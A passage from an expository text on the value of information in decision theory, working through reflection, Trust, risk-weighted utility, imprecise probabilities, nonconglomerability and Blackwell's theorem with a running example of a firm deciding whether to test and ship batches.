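| Better of the two | 0 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The inspection is worth 12.5 to the firm in dim light and would be worth 19.5 in daylight. The bad light reduces its value by 7, but an inspection that leaves the firm uncertain can still be well worth having.

### The reflection principle and the martingale property

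Everything in Graves's proof depends on the trust in step 2, which is the *reflection principle*. Writing P<sub>f</sub> for the agent's final probabilities, it says that

P(A | P<sub>f</sub>(A) = x) = x

Michael Goldstein, a statistician, and Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher, introduced principles of this kind in 1983 and 1984. The martingale property follows in one line. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A) is the average of P(A | P<sub>f</sub>(A) = x) over the possible values of x, weighted by how probable each value is. Reflection lets us replace each of those conditional probabilities with x itself:

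P(A) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(P<sub>f</sub>(A) = x) × x

For the firm, (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.2.

*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) distinguishes three principles called "reflection". The weakest requires only that the present probability lie within the range of possible future ones. The next requires it to equal their average, and the strongest is the conditional principle above. Huttegger calls the strongest one the "martingale property", so readers have to check which principle that term refers to. If the firm thought its future probability was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, its present 0.2 would be within the range but would not equal the average, 0.3.

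### A proof that needs no account of what the agent learns

Graves still assumes that the agent knows which partition its experience will affect. Skyrms drops that assumption too and requires only that the agent satisfy reflection. The agent may expect to see something it has never thought of, or it may be about to just sit and think. Let φ(p) be the expected utility of the best act when the agent's probabilities are p, and let E be the agent's present expectation.

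1. φ is convex, as the graph of the firm's two acts showed.
2. By Jensen's inequality, E[φ(P<sub>f</sub>)] ≥ φ(E[P<sub>f</sub>]).
3. By the martingale property, E[P<sub>f</sub>] = P, so the right-hand side is φ(P), the value of choosing now.
4. By reflection, the left-hand side is the present value of looking and then choosing.

With the firm's numbers, φ(0.5) = 0 and φ(0.1) = 70, which average 52.5, while φ(0.2) = 40.

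The first three steps need only the martingale property, but the theorem also needs step 4. E[φ(P<sub>f</sub>)] is what the agent now expects its *later self to expect*. This matches what the agent now expects to *get* only if it trusts its later self's probabilities.

### When the average is right but the belief tracks nothing

Suppose the inspector's impression depends on her mood and not on the casings. There is still a 0.25 chance that she concludes the batch is faulty with probability 0.5, and a 0.75 chance that she concludes it is faulty with probability 0.1. But the firm knows about her moods, so it thinks the batch is faulty with probability 0.2 whatever she concludes.

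| | Impression tracks the casings | Impression tracks her mood |
|---|---|---|
| Average final probability of a fault | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a fault, if she ends at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a fault, if she ends at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| What the firm expects her to expect | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| What the firm now expects to get | 52.5 | 30 |
| Value of the look | 12.5 | −10 |

She averages 30 because she ships three times in four, and each shipment is worth 40 on average. The batches she holds back are no worse than the others.

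Both columns satisfy the martingale property, because random swings that cancel out leave the average unchanged, but only the left-hand column satisfies reflection. To detect the problem, the firm has to check how often batches are faulty *when she ends at 0.5*. She isn't too pessimistic overall, so checking for that won't reveal the problem.

Most real inspectors are somewhere in between. Let *g* be the probability of a fault given that she ends at 0.5, with everything else unchanged. If the firm would still ship when she ends at 0.1, the look changes the firm's decision only when she ends at 0.5. The firm then gives up a shipment with an expected value of 100 − 300*g*. The look is therefore worth −0.25(100 − 300*g*) = 75*g* − 25, which is positive if *g* is above 1/3. An inspector who says 0.5 when *g* is 0.4 violates reflection, but her look is still worth 5.

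So for this decision, the firm only needs her probability to fall on the right side of the threshold for shipping, even if reflection fails. With different payoffs, the same inspector can do harm. If a faulty batch lost the firm 125 instead of 200, shipping would be the better act up to a fault probability of 4/9. She would hold the batch back because she put the probability at 0.5, but the right figure is 0.4, at which shipping is better. Her inspection would then be worth −2.5.

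### Ulysses and the Sirens

Ulysses has become the standard example of someone who has good reason not to trust their future opinions. He knows that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths but wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen put the story in the title of a 1995 paper.

Suppose Ulysses now thinks that steering toward the Sirens would wreck the ship with probability 0.95, and is sure that after hearing the song he will put it at 0.05. His possible future probabilities are all 0.05, so no weighted average of them can equal 0.95. He violates even the weakest of Huttegger's three principles, whereas the moody inspector violates only the strongest. His case is easier to spot because he only has to notice that he can predict which way his opinion will move.

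The ropes protect Ulysses by taking away his later choice. Because he has no say in the steering, he can listen to the song safely, but it then has no value to him for navigation. The firm can protect itself in the same way by ordering the batch shipped before the inspection.

It would be absurd for Ulysses to adopt 0.05 now just because he will hold it later. Huttegger says it is widely agreed that reflection is not a general requirement on changes of belief, since people forget things, fall for misinformation and are manipulated. Still, there is an argument that anyone who violates reflection can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose the firm with the moody inspector will bet at whatever odds it thinks fair. A bookmaker buys a ticket from the firm for 0.2. The ticket pays 1 if the batch is faulty, but the sale is void unless the inspector ends at 0.5. If she does, the firm adopts her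 opinion and buys the ticket back for 0.5, losing 0.3. The bookmaker also makes a side bet, fair by the firm's present odds, that pays the firm 0.225 if the inspector ends at 0.5 and costs it 0.075 if she doesn't. The firm loses 0.075 in total either way.

Critics have strongly disputed this argument, and the firm can avoid the problem by not adopting her opinion. On Huttegger's more modest reading, the argument supports reflection for an agent that regards its own future updating as rational, and Ulysses does not regard his that way.

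### Working backward from the value of looking

Skyrms starts with reflection and shows that looking never lowers expected utility. Huttegger reverses the argument. In a talk titled *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (Huttegger, 2014), he starts from roughly the premise that a genuine learning experience can't foreseeably lead someone to make worse decisions than they could have made before it. If this holds for every decision, the martingale principle follows, and so does reflection. Huttegger's *Reflection* (2017) presents this as one of three arguments for the principle, along with the betting argument and an argument that agents who satisfy it expect their probabilities to be more accurate.

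A side bet like the one in Neth's proof shows why the converse is plausible. Suppose the firm thinks a batch has a 0.4 probability of being faulty if the inspector ends at 0.5. Someone offers the firm a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the batch is faulty, but the bet is cancelled and the price refunded if she ends at any other figure. The firm would decline the ticket now but buy it after she looks and ends at 0.5. Ruling out every such ticket requires the two probabilities to be equal. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) uses measure theory to extend the argument from the value of information to cases with infinitely many possibilities.

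The words "whatever the decision" are essential here. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the equivalence fails if we consider only decisions about a single question. That ticket involves two questions, because its payoff depends on both the state of the batch and what the inspector ends up believing.

Another inspector ends up certain of a fault with probability 0.13 and certain that there is none with probability 0.77. Otherwise, she assigns a fault a probability of 0.75. She is always right when certain, but when she says 0.75 the true figure is 0.7. As long as the payoffs depend only on whether the batch is faulty, no set of options makes consulting her look harmful. If the small error at 0.75 leads to a wrong decision, the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain from the cases where she is certain of a fault. She still violates reflection,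 and also the martingale property, since her final probabilities average 0.205 rather than her initial 0.2. These violations don't matter to a firm that only has to decide about faults.

Huttegger's result turns the theorem into a test of what counts as learning. If an agent can foresee that a change in its beliefs would lead it to make worse decisions, that change isn't learning, whatever its cause. The objection that this makes the theorem true by definition has some force, since we can now dismiss any counterexample as not really learning. But the definition has consequences we can check, and Ulysses and the moody inspector both fail the test for reasons unrelated to saving the theorem.

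A more serious limitation is that the agent tests itself. If the firm mistook the inspector's moods for insight, it would satisfy reflection and expect to gain 12.5 from each look, but it would lose 10 on average. Passing the test shows only that the agent regards the process as learning, so we need the inspector's track record to find out whether the firm will benefit.

Huttegger's later work offers another test that doesn't require the agent to have probabilities about its own future probabilities. A change of belief passes if it could in principle have come from conditionalizing on *some* proposition, perhaps one that the agent has no words for. He proves that this is possible exactly when the present probabilities are a weighted average of the possible later ones, for some choice of weights. Ulysses fails this test as well. The moody inspector passes if we consider only her probabilities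 for faults, but fails once we include propositions about which belief she ends up with, so a checker has to include those propositions to catch her.

### Does conditionalization guarantee reflection?

Van Fraassen argued that reflection follows from conditionalization, the usual rule for updating beliefs. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, disputes the inference.

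The averaging in the graph argument is sound, but it involves only *present* conditional probabilities, and reflection is about future ones. To connect them, the agent must also be certain that its future probabilities will be the conditional ones, and an agent can conditionalize without being certain of this. Ann, who worries that she might commit the gambler's fallacy, violates reflection even if she goes on to conditionalize perfectly. The usual derivations also assume that agents have full access to their own beliefs, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

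One reply is to interpret the future probabilities as the ones the agent *plans* to have. Huttegger accepts this reading as reasonable, and under it the principles about ranges and averages follow for an agent that plans to conditionalize. But the firm will make its choice with the beliefs it actually has at that point, so to decide whether to look, it has to forecast those beliefs rather than rely on its plan.

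### Agents unsure what their evidence supports

Reflection runs into a different kind of trouble when an agent doubts whether its opinion is the one its evidence warrants. Dorst's 2016 draft of *Evidence* describes three engineers who have the same information about whether a plane is safe. Lois gives it a probability of 0.5, Mil 0.7 and Hiedi 0.9. Mil knows that at least one of them has judged the evidence correctly but doesn't know who. The following figures, chosen to match the ones in the draft, are one way to fill in her opinions:

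| Whose figure the evidence warrants | Mil's probability that this is so | Probability that the plane is safe, if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lois's, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mil's, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hiedi's, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.7, Mil's own figure. She then learns that 0.7 is exactly what the evidence warrants. Under Reflection, she should stay at 0.7, but she should actually drop to 0.6, because learning that she had judged the evidence correctly gives her new evidence. She had leaned toward Lois's view of the plane's controls and raised her figure out of respect for Hiedi, and she now knows that Hiedi was wrong.

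Dorst, in the published version of *Evidence*, proposes a weaker principle called *Trust*. In its simple form, it says that

P(A | the warranted probability of A is at least t) ≥ t

If Mil learns only that the warranted figure is at least 0.7, that rules out Lois, and Mil moves up to 0.75. If she learns only that it is at most 0.7, that rules out Hiedi, and she moves down to about 0.57. Both changes obey Trust, which also has a version for upper limits. It doesn't follow that she should stay at 0.7 if she learns both facts, because learning one changes what the other indicates. The full principle requires the same kind of deference after she learns any further fact.

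An agent that satisfies *Total Trust* always prefers to use free evidence. Dorst had argued that Trust was exactly the condition needed for this, but Dorst and colleagues later found that Trust does not guarantee it in every case and replaced it with Total Trust. Total Trust extends Trust from probabilities to estimates of any quantity. Conditional on the better-informed opinion putting a quantity at *t* or more, the agent's own estimate of it must also be at least *t*.

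The case of two acts shows why this is the right condition. Let the quantity be the utility of shipping minus the utility of holding back, and let *t* be 0. Given that the better-informed opinion favors shipping, the firm must then expect shipping to be at least as good as holding back, and vice versa. So the firm can't expect to lose by letting that opinion decide, even if it doesn't agree with the exact figure.

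For Dorst and colleagues, reflection is therefore too demanding a test of learning. A change of belief can be genuine learning even if it leaves the agent unsure what it ought to believe. This seems right, and it keeps the useful part of Huttegger's proposal, because Total Trust still rules out any change that the agent expects to make some decision worse.

Trust also implies that if someone's evidence warrants being certain of something, it warrants being certain that it does so. This conflicts with the usual description of the unmarked clock, on which people can't tell exactly what their glance has taught them. Dorst rejects that description. He proposes instead that the person makes a best guess at the hand's position and then tries to work out how far off the guess could be, so what they should believe no longer depends only on the hand's true position. Whether glances work like that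 is partly a question about eyesight. Keeping a record of how bets made after a glance have turned out would be an easier way to decide whether to make them.

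## Checking that the agent maximizes expected utility

An agent can update perfectly on a free test and still have reason to turn it down. Good's proof assumes that the agent values each act by averaging its utilities, weighted by one definite probability for each state. Decision theorists have proposed serious alternatives to both the averaging and the definite probabilities.

### Two kinds of caution

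The theorem can still apply to a cautious agent. Suppose shipping a faulty batch would also lose the firm its best customer, lowering the utility from −200 to −450. Shipping untested is then worth (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 450) = −10, so the firm doesn't ship. But it would ship after a pass on the 60% test, so that test is worth (0.48 × 100) − (0.08 × 450) = 12. The firm is cautious only because a bad outcome would be very bad for it, and expected utility already takes that into account.

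The philosopher Lara Buchak defends another kind of caution, in which the agent gives bad outcomes extra weight *because* they are the worst ones on offer. To calculate *risk-weighted expected utility*, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes ordered from worst (u<sub>1</sub>) to best (u<sub>n</sub>), and p<sub>i</sub> as the probability of getting u<sub>i</sub> or better, the formula is

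REU = u<sub>1</sub> + r(p<sub>2</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + ... + r(p<sub>n</sub>)(u<sub>n</sub> − u<sub>n−1</sub>)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses an agent with r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> as its main example of a cautious agent. Such an agent prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $10, even if it values every dollar equally, because the chance is worth only 0.5<sup>2</sup> × $10 = $2.50 to it.

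Give the firm this rule and its original payoffs. Shipping untested is worth −200 + (0.8<sup>2</sup> × 300) = −8, so it holds back and gets 0. Now someone offers it the 60% test for free. After a pass, the batch is sound with probability 0.857, and shipping is worth −200 + (0.857<sup>2</sup> × 300) = 20.4, so the firm would ship. After a fail it would hold back. Taking the test therefore gives it 100 with probability 0.48, nothing with probability 0.44, and −200 with probability 0.08. Before the test, the firm values that prospect at

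−200 + (0.92<sup>2</sup> × 200) + (0.48<sup>2</sup> × 100) = −7.7

That is less than 0, so the firm refuses the test.

The agent refuses because of the 8% chance that a faulty batch passes. Squaring nearly doubles the weight on that loss, from 0.08 to 0.15, and roughly halves the weight on the gain, from 0.48 to 0.23. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such refusals in the same way, saying that evidence can mislead and that for some agents the gains from good evidence don't make up for that risk.

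| Accuracy of test | Value to a firm that maximizes expected utility | Value to the risk-weighted firm |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | −15.0 |
| 60% | 0 | −7.7 |
| 70% | 4 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 28 | 43.9 |
| 100% | 40 | 64 |

The risk-weighted firm refuses tests with an accuracy between about 53% and 65%. (Below 53%, it wouldn't ship even after a pass, so the test is worth 0.) But it values a good test more than the ordinary firm does, because it never ships an untested product. Anyone who watched it only with good tests would think it especially eager for information.

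### Refusing information and violating independence

The firm's preferences conflict with the independence axiom. If it knew the batch had passed, it would rather ship than hold back. Yet before it knows the result, it prefers "hold back whatever happens" to "ship after a pass, hold back after a fail". Both plans hold back after a fail, so by the axiom that case shouldn't affect which plan it prefers.

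*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that any violation of the axiom leads an agent to refuse free information in some situation. The argument follows the firm's case. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers "A if the coin lands heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", and it can look at the coin for free before it chooses. If it looks and sees heads, it will take B, so looking gives it the mixture with B. It prefers the mixture with A, which it can get by choosing without looking, so it refuses to look.

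Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, and that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. Under these assumptions, an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if it never refuses free information, so the converse of Good's theorem also holds for such agents.

One objection is that the argument tacitly assumes that the agent's present plans agree with its later choices, which is close to assuming independence itself. Wakker replies that the agent only has to *foresee* taking B after heads, not approve of it, and that the argument works because the agent doesn't approve. Wakker concedes more to the objection that the argument is circular, because a defender of independence can answer any apparent counterexample by saying that the information must have changed something besides the agent's probabilities.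 Wakker accepts that readers may therefore prefer to treat the result as a proposal about how to set up decision theory rather than a proof that independence is rational.

### Refusing evidence for the sake of accuracy

Buchak raised the possibility that the firm may be right to refuse the 60% test as a business decision but wrong to refuse it as an inquirer who wants accurate beliefs. Oddie's theorem about expected accuracy seems to support this, but Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that the theorem also fails for agents who are cautious about risk. If such caution is reasonable when pursuing money, they see no reason why it should be unreasonable when pursuing accuracy.

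They first have to choose a measure of accuracy. The usual one is minus the squared distance between a probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 or 0. But a firm with r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> that thinks the batch is sound with probability 0.8 would, on that measure, expect 0.64 to be a more accurate opinion than its own. Campbell-Moore and Salow want a measure on which the agent rates its own probability best. For this r, one that works is

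−(v − x)<sup>2</sup> / max(x, 1 − x)

where x is the probability and v is the truth. On this measure, keeping its present 0.8 has a risk-weighted value of −0.320 for the firm, while taking the 60% test has −0.329, so it should refuse the test for the sake of accuracy alone. The 90% test comes out at −0.183 and is well worth taking.

They prove that every agent with a smooth r and r(p) < p for p between 0 and 1 faces cases like this. The cases arise when evidence would move a probability only slightly from a starting value other than one half. Even a 51% test, which would never change what the firm ships, comes out at −0.321.

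This result is conditional. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or Buchak's kind of caution is irrational. Allowing an inquirer to adopt any reasonable attitude to risk, including neutrality, softens the result, because gathering the evidence is then always permitted, though not always required.

### Observations that make probabilities less precise

The theorem also assumes definite probabilities, and people don't always act as if they had them. Pettigrew describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but also a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. The usual explanation is that people prefer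 bets with known odds.

Some philosophers think rational agents can have *imprecise probabilities*, represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such agents. The problem comes from *dilation*, which occurs when every possible result of an observation would make some probability less precise.

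Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives a simple example. You have little idea whether Germany will win the next World Cup, so your probability that it will is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin. Let a "match" mean that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or that Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Since the coin is fair, a match has a probability of exactly 0.5, whatever Germany's chances. If you then see heads, a match requires Germany to win, so its probability is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If you see tails, a match requires Germany not to win, and the range is the same.

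The firm can be in the same position. Suppose the batch came from line X or line Y, with equal probability. The firm knows that the fault rate across both lines is 0.2 but doesn't know how the faults divide between them. If line X has a fault rate of *q*, line Y has a rate of 0.4 − *q*, and *q* could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Before the firm reads the label on the crate, which shows the line, the probability of a fault is exactly 0.2 and shipping is worth exactly 40. After the firm reads it, whichever line it shows, the probability of a fault spreads to the whole range from 0 to 0.4, and the value of shipping to the range from −20 to 100.

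Under the *gamma-maximin* rule, an agent picks the act with the highest minimum expected utility. After reading the label, the firm would hold back, because the minimum is −20 for shipping and 0 for holding back. It can foresee this, so reading the label is worth 0 and leaving it covered is worth 40. The firm would therefore pay up to 40 to keep the label covered.

Bradley and Steele picture the set of probabilities as a committee with one member for each. A member who blames line X for all the faults would, if deciding alone, read the label, hold back a batch from X and ship one from Y, for an average of 50. By Good's theorem, every member thinks that reading the label and then deciding *alone* is worth at least 40. But the committee shouldn't vote unanimously to look, because no member will be deciding alone. Once they have read the label, the members will disagree, and the committee will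 follow gamma-maximin and hold the batch back.

### A rule that never requires ignorance

Bradley and Steele prefer the *non-dominated-set rule* (NDS), which excludes an act only if another act has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. After the firm reads the label, neither shipping nor holding back has higher expected utility under every probability, so the firm may do either.

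That makes looking harder to evaluate in advance. The member who blames line X has to consider four ways the committee might respond to the label, worth −10, 0, 40 or 50 on average, against 40 for not looking. On Bradley and Steele's version of the rule, not looking would exclude looking only if every member valued it above their highest figure for looking. This can't happen, because the rule always permits the act a member thinks best after each result, so by Good's theorem the member's highest figure for looking is at least the value of not looking. An agent that follows NDS may therefore always accept free evidence.

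The firm may also refuse to look, even if it has to pay to refuse. NDS rules out paying to stay ignorant only if every member assigns it a lower expected utility than the *lowest* that any member assigns to looking. If the firm had to pay to keep the label covered, it could pay as much as 50 without violating NDS, although the decision is worth only 40 to it. NDS never requires a foolish choice here, but it does little to prevent one.

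Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better than this. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, mention a rule that never permits the refusal. The agent considers only acts that are best under at least one probability in its set, then chooses among them using the least informative probability. For the firm, that is the one with a fault rate of 0.2 on both lines, so the firm ships whatever the label shows, and reading the label does no harm. But the agent then chooses using one definite probability, which is what believers in imprecision wanted to avoid.

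### Infinitely many possible results

Even an agent that conditionalizes, has definite probabilities and maximizes expected utility can have reason to refuse a free look if the look has infinitely many possible results. Probabilities must add up over any finite list of exclusive possibilities. Standard probability theory also requires *countable additivity*, under which they add up over an infinite list as well. Some theorists reject this requirement because it rules out a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers. Each number would have probability 0, but countable additivity would require these zeros to add up to 1.

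This case adapts an example that Pedersen and Wheeler trace to the mathematician Lester Dubins. Suppose a sound batch gets its serial number from such a lottery, while a faulty batch gets number 1 with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, number 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the firm reads the number 7, the probability of "sound and number 7" is 0, while the probability of "faulty and number 7" is positive. The firm therefore becomes certain that the batch is faulty, as it would after reading any other number.

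So the firm assigns a probability of 0.2 to a fault, but knows that reading the serial number will raise this to 1. This is *nonconglomerability*: a probability lies outside the range of values it could have after an observation. Without looking, the firm would ship, with an expected payoff of 40. After looking, it would hold the batch back and get 0, so a free look at the serial number costs it 40. Good's proof fails at line 2, which writes the probability of each state as a sum over the possible results. For a sound batch every term is 0, so the terms don't add up to 0.8.

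Pedersen and Wheeler credit Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane with showing that any case of nonconglomerability can lead an agent to violate dominance, the principle of not choosing an act when another is sure to do better. The title of a 1996 paper by the same three statisticians, "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion", describes the firm's situation well.

This isn't a concern when checking a real test, because real instruments have finitely many readings. If serial numbers stopped at one million, the firm would hold back batches numbered 18 or lower and ship the rest, and the serial number would be almost as good as a perfect test.

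### Is the rule at fault, or the theorem?

Wakker would like every theory of rational choice to have agents accept free information, and offers the 1988 result as an argument for the independence axiom. Pedersen and Wheeler report that Teddy Seidenfeld attributes the refusals under gamma-maximin to that decision rule rather than to dilation. Bradley and Steele also think it a serious defect if a rule *requires* an agent to pay to remain ignorant, since a sensible person with unhelpful evidence would ignore it. They would keep imprecise probabilities and accept that refusing free information is sometimes permissible.

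In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues against two critics that agents who maximize risk-weighted utility are rational. Wheeler concludes that the value-of-information theorem covers far fewer cases than its admirers suppose. Pedersen and Wheeler find it odd that some authors treat the theorem as a general principle of rationality while they are undecided about countable additivity, which the theorem needs when there are infinitely many possible results.

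Wakker's converse shows that violating independence and refusing information go together, but this doesn't easily settle whether either is reasonable. Someone who finds the usual choices in Allais's puzzle reasonable has in effect already accepted some refusals. They learn from the result how much such refusals sacrifice, which varies. The risk-weighted firm refuses a weak test because of a real chance that it will ship a faulty batch. The gamma-maximin firm's refusal seems much harder to defend, because the firm would give up nearly all of an expected 40 to avoid reading a label, though it knows now that shipping would be worth 40 on average if it ignored the label.

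### Keeping to a plan

All the refusals so far assume *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts its own later choice, treats it as fixed, and does the best it can now. Under *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, the agent adopts the plan that looks best in advance and sticks to it even if it would later prefer something else, so the firm could ignore what it had read.

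For a resolute agent, Savage's argument about plans works again, because looking adds plans and removes none. With the 60% test, the risk-weighted firm's plans are worth:

- Hold back whatever happens: 0
- Ship after a pass, hold back after a fail: −7.7
- Ship whatever happens: −8
- Hold back after a pass, ship after a fail: −34.9

The risk-weighted firm adopts the first plan, and the test is worth 0 instead of −7.7. The gamma-maximin firm plans to ship whatever the label shows, which is worth exactly 40, so it has no reason to keep the label covered. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this rescue of the theorem somewhat trivial, and in these two cases the firm does ignore what it sees. With the 90% test, though, the risk-weighted firm's best plan is to ship after a pass, and it gains 43.9, as before.

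In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye proposes a general principle that a resolute agent, one certain to follow the best plan available to it, should prefer more evidence to less, because more evidence makes more plans available. Ye argues that people who reject independence can accept this principle, since they can still use their own rule to decide which plan is best.

The plan may be hard to carry out. The risk-weighted firm plans to hold back after a pass on the 60% test, but once it sees a pass, it values shipping at 20.4 and holding back at 0. Wakker's argument assumes that the agent cannot settle its later choice in advance. Sometimes an agent can, as when a firm gives the warehouse a standing order or installs a machine that acts on the result. If only its own earlier decision binds the firm, it is safer to predict that it would ship after a pass and that it will refuse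 the test because it foresees this.

Resolute choice is most useful, and strangest, in the serial-number example. A firm that plans to hold back batches numbered 10 or lower and ship the rest expects 79.96, almost as much as with a perfect test. But to follow this plan, it would have to ship batch number 5,000 even though its own conditional probabilities made it certain that the batch was faulty.

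## Comparing two sources of information

Suppose the firm can have the 60% test or the 90% test for free, but not both. Good's theorem can't settle the choice, because it compares each test only with having no test. Ye counts this as one of the theorem's two main weaknesses. The 90% test is the right choice for every agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goals and beliefs about the batch. But for most pairs of tests, the right choice depends on the agent's goals and beliefs.

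### Turning a good test into a worse one

The firm could make a 60% test out of the 90% test. It would run the 90% test, toss a fair coin three times, and reverse the result if exactly one toss landed heads, which has probability 3/8. A sound batch would then pass with probability (0.9 × 5/8) + (0.1 × 3/8) = 0.6, and a faulty one with probability (0.1 × 5/8) + (0.9 × 3/8) = 0.4, as with the 60% test.

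This is an example of *garbling*, which means adding random noise to an observation's result without looking at the state again. The noise may depend on the result, but not on whether the batch is really sound. Let P(r | s) be the probability that the original observation gives result *r* in state *s*, and let g(t | r) be the probability that the noise turns *r* into *t*. The garbled observation then gives *t* in state *s* with probability

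Q(t | s) = Σ<sub>r</sub> g(t | r) P(r | s)

Adding noise to the 60% test can't turn it into the 90% test. Suppose the firm runs the 60% test and reports a pass with probability *j* if the result is a pass and *k* if it is a fail. To match the 90% test, *j* and *k* must satisfy 0.6*j* + 0.4*k* = 0.9 and 0.4*j* + 0.6*k* = 0.1. The only solution is *j* = 2.5 and *k* = −1.5, which aren't probabilities.

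### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell connected garbling with usefulness. According to *Blackwell's theorem*, these two statements about observations A and B are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- A is worth at least as much as B to every agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its utilities and starting probabilities.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that the first statement implies the second. He proved the converse only for two states, and wrote that he didn't know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein then proved it for observations with finitely many results, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Pettigrew notes that economists usually cite Blackwell where philosophers cite Good.

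The easy direction is that a garbling is never better than the original:

1. Take any plan for B, with an act d(t) for each result *t*.
2. An agent with A can copy the plan. It looks at A's result *r*, uses a random device to turn *r* into *t* with probability g(t | r), and then does d(t).
3. In every state, each act now has the same probability as it had with B. The copy therefore has the same expected utility as the original plan, whatever the utilities are.
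4. After each *r*, the copy picks an act at random. A random pick is worth an average of what the acts are worth, so the best single act after *r* is worth at least as much.
5. Choosing the best act after each result of A is therefore worth at least as much as any plan for B.

For example, shipping after a pass and holding back after a fail is worth 32 with the 60% test. A firm with the 90% test can copy this plan by following the result with probability 5/8 and doing the opposite with probability 3/8, which is worth (5/8 × 68) − (3/8 × 28) = 32. If the firm always follows the result, it gets 68.

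Good's theorem is the special case in which B has only one possible result, as with a machine that prints "done" for every batch. This machine is a garbling of any test, since anyone can throw away the test's result and print "done" instead. A plan for the machine is a single act, so having it is worth the same as choosing now. By step 5, looking first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* also describes the nonnegative value of new information as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

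The easy direction also follows from Good's theorem. Suppose the firm sees a pass from the garbled test and puts the probability of a fault at 0.14. It then uncovers the original result, which moves the probability to 0.03 (with probability 0.83) or 0.69 (with probability 0.17). Uncovering the result is a free observation, so it can't lower the firm's expected utility. Once the firm knows the original result, the garbled one adds no information about the batch.

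### Two tests with opposite strengths

Test X catches every fault but fails half of the sound batches. Test Y passes every sound batch but misses half of the faults.

With the firm's usual payoffs, shipping untested is worth 40. A batch passes X with probability 0.4, and only sound batches pass, so shipping those that pass contributes 0.4 × 100 = 40. A batch that fails X is faulty with probability 1/3, so shipping it is worth 0, the same as holding it back. X is therefore worth 40 − 40 = 0. Y passes all the sound batches and half of the faulty ones, so shipping those that pass contributes (0.8 × 100) − (0.1 × 200) = 60. The firm holds back the batches that fail Y because they are certainly faulty, so Y is worth 60 − 40 = 20.

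Now suppose shipping a faulty batch would lose the firm 1,000. Without a test, the firm ships nothing and gets 0. With X, it can ship the batches that pass and get 40. With Y, shipping the batches that pass would contribute 80 − 100 = −20, so the firm ships nothing. X is now worth 40, and Y is worth 0.

If a firm would ship without a test, a test can help only by finding batches to hold back. Y is better for this because a fail on Y proves a fault. If the firm would hold back without a test, it needs to find batches it can safely ship, and X is better because a pass on X proves that a batch is sound. The tests are equally valuable if the firm would be indifferent without one. These rankings hold for any decision between shipping and holding back in which holding back pays 0.

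Since each test is sometimes better, the theorem implies that neither is a garbling of the other, which we can also check directly. A firm with X can imitate Y only if it never reports a fail for a sound batch. Sound batches can pass or fail X, so the firm would have to report a pass every time and would catch no faults. A firm with Y can imitate X only if it never reports a pass for a faulty batch. Faulty batches can pass or fail Y, so the firm could never report a pass.

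No single score can solve this problem. Y gives the right answer for 90% of the firm's batches and X for only 60%, and Y also has the higher information gain, 0.27 bits to X's 0.17. A firm that would lose 1,000 on a faulty batch should still choose X. According to *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), economists usually require a measure of information to agree with Blackwell's ranking, which means it must never score a garbling higher than the original. Such a measure can still rank X and Y either way. Which of them is better depends on what the agent wants, which matters for arguments that agents with different goals will seek the same things.

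### Why some decision must favor the other test

The hard direction of the theorem is that if B isn't a garbling of A, then B is strictly better than A for some decision. X and Y show how the proof works.

Savage's argument about plans seems at first to be no help in comparing two tests, since the firm has four plans with either one. Ye gets around this by looking at what each plan makes the firm do in each *state*. We can plot a plan as a point (*h*, *v*), where *h* is the share of sound batches it ships and *v* is the share of faulty ones. With X, the firm's four plans are:

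- Ship nothing: (0, 0)
- Ship only passes: (0.5, 0)
- Ship everything: (1, 1)
- Ship only fails: (0.5, 1)

By choosing among these at random, the firm can reach every point in the parallelogram with these corners, but no point outside it. Shipping only the batches that pass Y gives the point (1, 0.5), which is outside.

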